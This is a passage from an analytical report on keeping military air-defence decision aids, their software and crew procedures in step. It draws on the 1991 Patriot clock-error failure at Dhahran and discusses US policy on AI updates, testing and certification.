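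The Army tests units in ten-day exercises at Hohenfels, Germany. *Maintaining Air Superiority* (Yazdanpanah and Heck, 2026) describes these exercises and reports persistent gaps between what air-defence doctrine requires and what units do (full text on DVIDS, the US military's media service). In April 2026, the ITEC conference session *Forging the joint kill chain* (2026) presented a shared simulation in which US and coalition forces train and certify together for air and missile defence. The organisers offered it as a model for NATO. Joint practice of this kind would address one of the Gettysburg's main weaknesses if it included failed data links and wrong classifications.

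### Where training stops helping

Suppose training cuts the ship's officers' median time from 20 seconds to 15 and the spread, σ, from 0.5 to 0.37. In the last column of the table, the equipment also works 10 seconds faster.

| Missile speed (metres a second) | Late before training | Late after training | Training and faster equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 400 | 24% | 4% | 0.6% |
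| 500 | 63% | 37% | 6% |
| 800 | 100% | 100% | 87% |

The training helps a great deal against missiles flying at 400 metres a second. At 500, the officers are still late more than a third of the time unless the equipment also becomes faster. At 800, even 10 extra seconds are usually not enough. A navy that expects such missiles needs earlier detection or faster equipment. Otherwise, its commanders must decide before the engagement whether to let the ship fire automatically.

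## Keeping concepts of operations, software and models in step

A CONOPS speeds up a crew's decisions only while the aid's software follows the same rules. If the navy revises the document but not the software, the aid's advice can conflict with the crew's judgment even when both are based on a correct reading of the track, and the crew spends part of its 47 seconds finding out why.

An old procedure can also cancel the benefit of faster software. US forces plan daily air sorties on a decades-old 72-hour cycle, and CSET suggests that decision aids offer a chance to revisit it. Until planners change the cycle, an aid that finishes its step in minutes mostly lengthens the wait before the next one.

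### A new rule and an old aid

Suppose that under the invented ship's CONOPS, the crew must treat a track with no IFF reply as hostile when time is short. After a friendly-fire accident, the navy adds a step requiring the crew to check first that the ship's own IFF is working, which takes 5 seconds, but nobody reprograms the aid. A track then appears while the ship's IFF is down. The aid recommends firing, but the crew follows the new CONOPS and calls the track unknown. The officer needs another 15 seconds to work out that the aid and the crew are using different rules.

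| Crew's rule | Aid's rule | Time left to decide | Late decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 47 seconds | 4% |
| New | New | 42 seconds | 7% |
| New | Old | 27 seconds | 27% |

The extra check adds a little time however well the navy introduces it, but the mismatch adds far more. A hurried officer might also end the argument by accepting the aid's advice, which would repeat the mistake the new rule was meant to prevent.

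A disagreement can also be a real warning about the track, so it would help if the aid displayed the rule behind its advice, for example "No IFF reply: treat as hostile (rules of 3 January)". An officer who knew the rule had changed in March could then dismiss the advice within a few seconds.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. If the software gets the new rule first, the aid may hold back its recommendation until someone confirms that the IFF works. A crew that does not know about this step will think the aid is slow.

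### From a new threat to a retrained crew

An update has to pass through several steps before crew and aid are back in agreement. The durations here are invented:

| Step | Days needed | Finished on day |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices that a threat or policy has changed | 5 | 5 |
| Staff revise the CONOPS | 10 | 15 |
| Programmers revise the software | 15 | 30 |
| Testers check it | 30 | 60 |
| Units receive and install it | 10 | 70 |
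| Crews retrain | 5 | 75 |

If the navy issues the new document on day 15, the crew and the aid will follow different rules for 55 days. If it waits until day 70, both will follow the same rule until then, but one the navy already knows is wrong. For a safety rule, it is better to issue the document on day 15 and switch off the aid's advice on tracks with no IFF reply. The crew would see "no recommendation" for those tracks and still get advice on the others. Designers have to build in that switch beforehand.

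The Pentagon's guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*), but faster programming shortens only one of these steps. Even if programmers finished in a day, the example would still take 61 days. CSET recommends that other units copy the 18th Airborne Corps, where operators and software engineers develop tools together. That could also shorten the first step, because the engineers would hear about a problem sooner.

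Versions can differ between units too. If each of ten ships has a 90 percent chance of having installed the latest release, there is only a 35 percent chance that all ten have it. Ships that share tracks could then get different advice about the same aircraft.

### A version check before each watch

A crew could catch most mismatches by comparing its equipment with a one-page list from headquarters before each watch. The list would give:

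- the versions of the CONOPS, software and model that testers have approved for use together;
- the date of the newest threat data;
- known faults in each version, and what to do about them;
- how long the system may run before a restart.

Having the approved combination matters more than having the newest version of each item. On day 20 of the example, a ship could have the latest document and the latest available software, yet the two might not match.

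A company may change a model it hosts without giving it a new name or number, and the crew's check would then miss the change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, proposes a standard "AI Bill of Materials". If it listed the exact version of every component, crews would have a reliable record to check against.

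### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have engaged it did not fire. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, the radar had looked for the Scud in the wrong place because of a timing error that the Army had known about for two weeks.

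Engineers designed Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles, and to move often, operating for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf, the Army placed it at fixed sites, where it had to watch for ballistic missiles around the clock with software still suited to the original use.

Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits. It therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds with every tenth it counted. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second:

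*3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds*

A third of a second matters because of how Patriot tracked a missile. After the first detection, the system predicted where the missile would be next and examined only a small area around that point, the range gate. GAO calculated how far the clock error moved the gate:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
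| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a missile flying at about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because the system could no longer track a Scud once the gate had shifted by half, which took about 20 hours, and this battery had been running for about 100 hours.

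The Army responded quickly at first:

| Date in February | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | Israeli data show a 20 percent shift of the gate after 8 hours |
| 16 | The Army releases corrected software |
| 21 | The Patriot office warns users about "very long run times" |
| 25 | The Scud hits the barracks |
| 26 | The corrected software reaches Dhahran |

The correction took five days to prepare and ten to deliver, because the Army had to arrange wartime transport by air and road. Installing new software also meant shutting a battery down for one to two hours.

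Crews could have avoided the fault without the new software by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Three restarts a day would have taken at most four and a half minutes. But the warning of 21 February did not specify how many hours counted as a very long run time. Army officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target, and they never used the Israeli data to work out the limit, though the calculation is simple. If the gate shifts by 20 percent in 8 hours, it shifts by 50 percent in 20 hours.

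Telling the crew to restart the system at least every 8 hours until the new software arrived would probably have kept the battery able to track the Scud, although it might still have missed. Checking version numbers alone would not have helped, because Dhahran had no newer version to install. The crew's list would have been useful if it had included the known fault and its workaround.

The Army also learned of the problem from an ally. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders chose not to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders could cause an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and their data exposed the fault. The US commanders' worry was understandable in wartime, but a force that doesn't record how its systems perform may learn of an error only after an accident.

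### Updating by calendar or by event

Cruz and colleagues wanted the CONOPS updated annually, and the aid's algorithms and data on enemy tactics updated at least monthly, with extra updates when needed. They rated an outdated CONOPS as unlikely because the Pentagon requires annual updates, but in another entry they conceded that updates "are not always followed".

Software and methods can change several times within a year of war. The Army modified Patriot's software six times during the Gulf conflict. Russian and Ukrainian forces have often changed their jamming methods and drone software within weeks.

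A simple model shows how much the interval matters. Suppose threats change at random times, and each update takes 15 days to reach the crew, as the Patriot correction did after the Israeli data arrived. An aid is outdated whenever it lacks at least one change:

| Average time between changes | Outdated with annual updates | With monthly updates | With an update after every change |
|---|---|---|---|
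| One year | 39% of the time | 8% | 4% |
| Three months | 79% | 28% | 15% |
| Two weeks | 99% | 86% | 66% |

Updating after every change does best in each row, but with a change every two weeks the aid is still outdated 66 percent of the time. Shortening delivery from 15 days to 3 would cut that to 19 percent. Monthly updates with the same 3-day delivery would leave the aid outdated 67 percent of the time. A force that faces a fast-changing enemy therefore needs both updates after every change and quick delivery.

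The last column assumes that somebody notices every change at once. If staff miss one change in five, and four changes occur in a year, there is a 59 percent chance that they miss at least one. Nothing would then prompt them to correct it until the next regular review, and that helps only if the reviewers look at new evidence. For the school in Minab, they seem to have just renewed the date.

It is probably best to update after certain events and keep scheduled updates as a backstop. The events should include changes in how crews use the system. A rule requiring every battery to report running for longer than its designers intended could have alerted the Army months before the Israeli data did. Other useful triggers are a weapon that the aid fails to recognise, repeated sensor faults, and a sudden rise in how often crews reject the aid's advice.

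### What the rules require

The main US rules on autonomy in weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires the armed services to review training, tactics and doctrine "periodically" but sets no interval. The services must also certify that operators have been trained.

The directive requires appropriate testing of any change made after a system's first operational tests, to ensure that the change has not weakened critical safety features. If a change creates a new operating state, testers must examine how the system behaves in it. The services must also watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for more tests. Testers must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data.

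Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, and a modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those already approved. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised systems that defend crewed ships and staffed bases against urgent attacks. A ship's missile defence would therefore normally need testing but not senior approval.

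These requirements may change soon. NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive, which dates from 2012, had never had a fixed revision cycle. A former official told Breaking Defense that 90 days was tight. Another, Horowitz, who helped write the previous administration's policies, saw more continuity than change in the memorandum.

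NSPM-11 also called for standard testing methods within 120 days and for a policy on AI in all national security systems, which could cover the decision aids that the directive leaves out. The UK already has broader rules. JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers the safety, quality and security of AI across defence throughout its life.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 puts more weight on speed, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). It orders the department's AI office to arrange for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. It also lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law.

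The board's powers could affect Directive 3000.09, because the directive is Pentagon policy, not law. The strategy doesn't name the directive, which itself lets the deputy secretary waive only the senior review in urgent cases. But the board can't waive the defence act for 2026, which, according to Courtney, requires a team to develop performance standards and testing procedures for AI models across the department.

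### How fast to replace a model

There is a strong case for updating quickly when the old version has a known fault. Each day the correction was delayed, the battery at Dhahran remained unable to track Scuds once it had run for about 20 hours. Enemies also adapt, so a model that passed careful tests last year may fail against the drones they use now.

Current procedures take much longer than 30 days. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, reports that permission to run new software on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer. An Army tool with permission for an office network needs another assessment before soldiers can use it in the field. The services also don't have to accept each other's test results. The monthly board deals with obstacles one at a time, and a request that just misses a meeting could spend most of the 30 days waiting for the next. Courtney recommends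 a standing certification process with several tiers, which seems a better way to save time than case-by-case waivers.

Whether to install an update before testing is finished depends on which version is likely to do more harm. Suppose an update removes a fault that causes one serious error in 1,000 engagements, but may contain a new fault that would cause one in 100. Installing it at once is better if the chance of the new fault is below 10 percent. Testers can rarely estimate that chance well for a completely new model, but they may be able to for a small correction like the one to Patriot's clock.

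Small Wars Journal argues that NSPM-11 assumes speed and safety can advance in parallel, although they have historically traded off. Some of the work can run in parallel. Testers can run the new model on live data, without showing its advice to the crew, while the old model stays in use. Retraining is harder to overlap with testing because crews must learn how the new model fails, which nobody knows until testing is well under way.

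A more accurate model can make a crew perform worse if they don't know what has changed. Suppose half of a ship's tracks are helicopters and half are drones. The old model misidentifies 10 percent of helicopters and 1 percent of drones, so the crew has learned to double-check every helicopter. The new model misidentifies 1 percent of helicopters and 5 percent of drones, which lowers the overall error rate from 5.5 to 3 percent. But if the crew still checks only helicopters and catches every error there, the errors it misses rise from 0.5 to 2.5 percent of all tracks.

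The strategy directs officials to measure how fast they deploy models, how much people use them and how the models affect missions. It does not call for a count of crews trained on the current version. But it requires each service to appoint someone to develop AI tools together with ways of fighting, and that person could keep the list of approved combinations.

Comparing the old and new models would shorten retraining. If testers run both on 1,000 recorded tracks and the outputs differ on 40, instructors can take a crew through those 40 cases in about an hour. The comparison misses errors that both models make, so the new model still needs its own tests. A crew that gets a new model every month would need a session each time. If the fleet can't spare the time, it should replace models less often and send urgent corrections separately.
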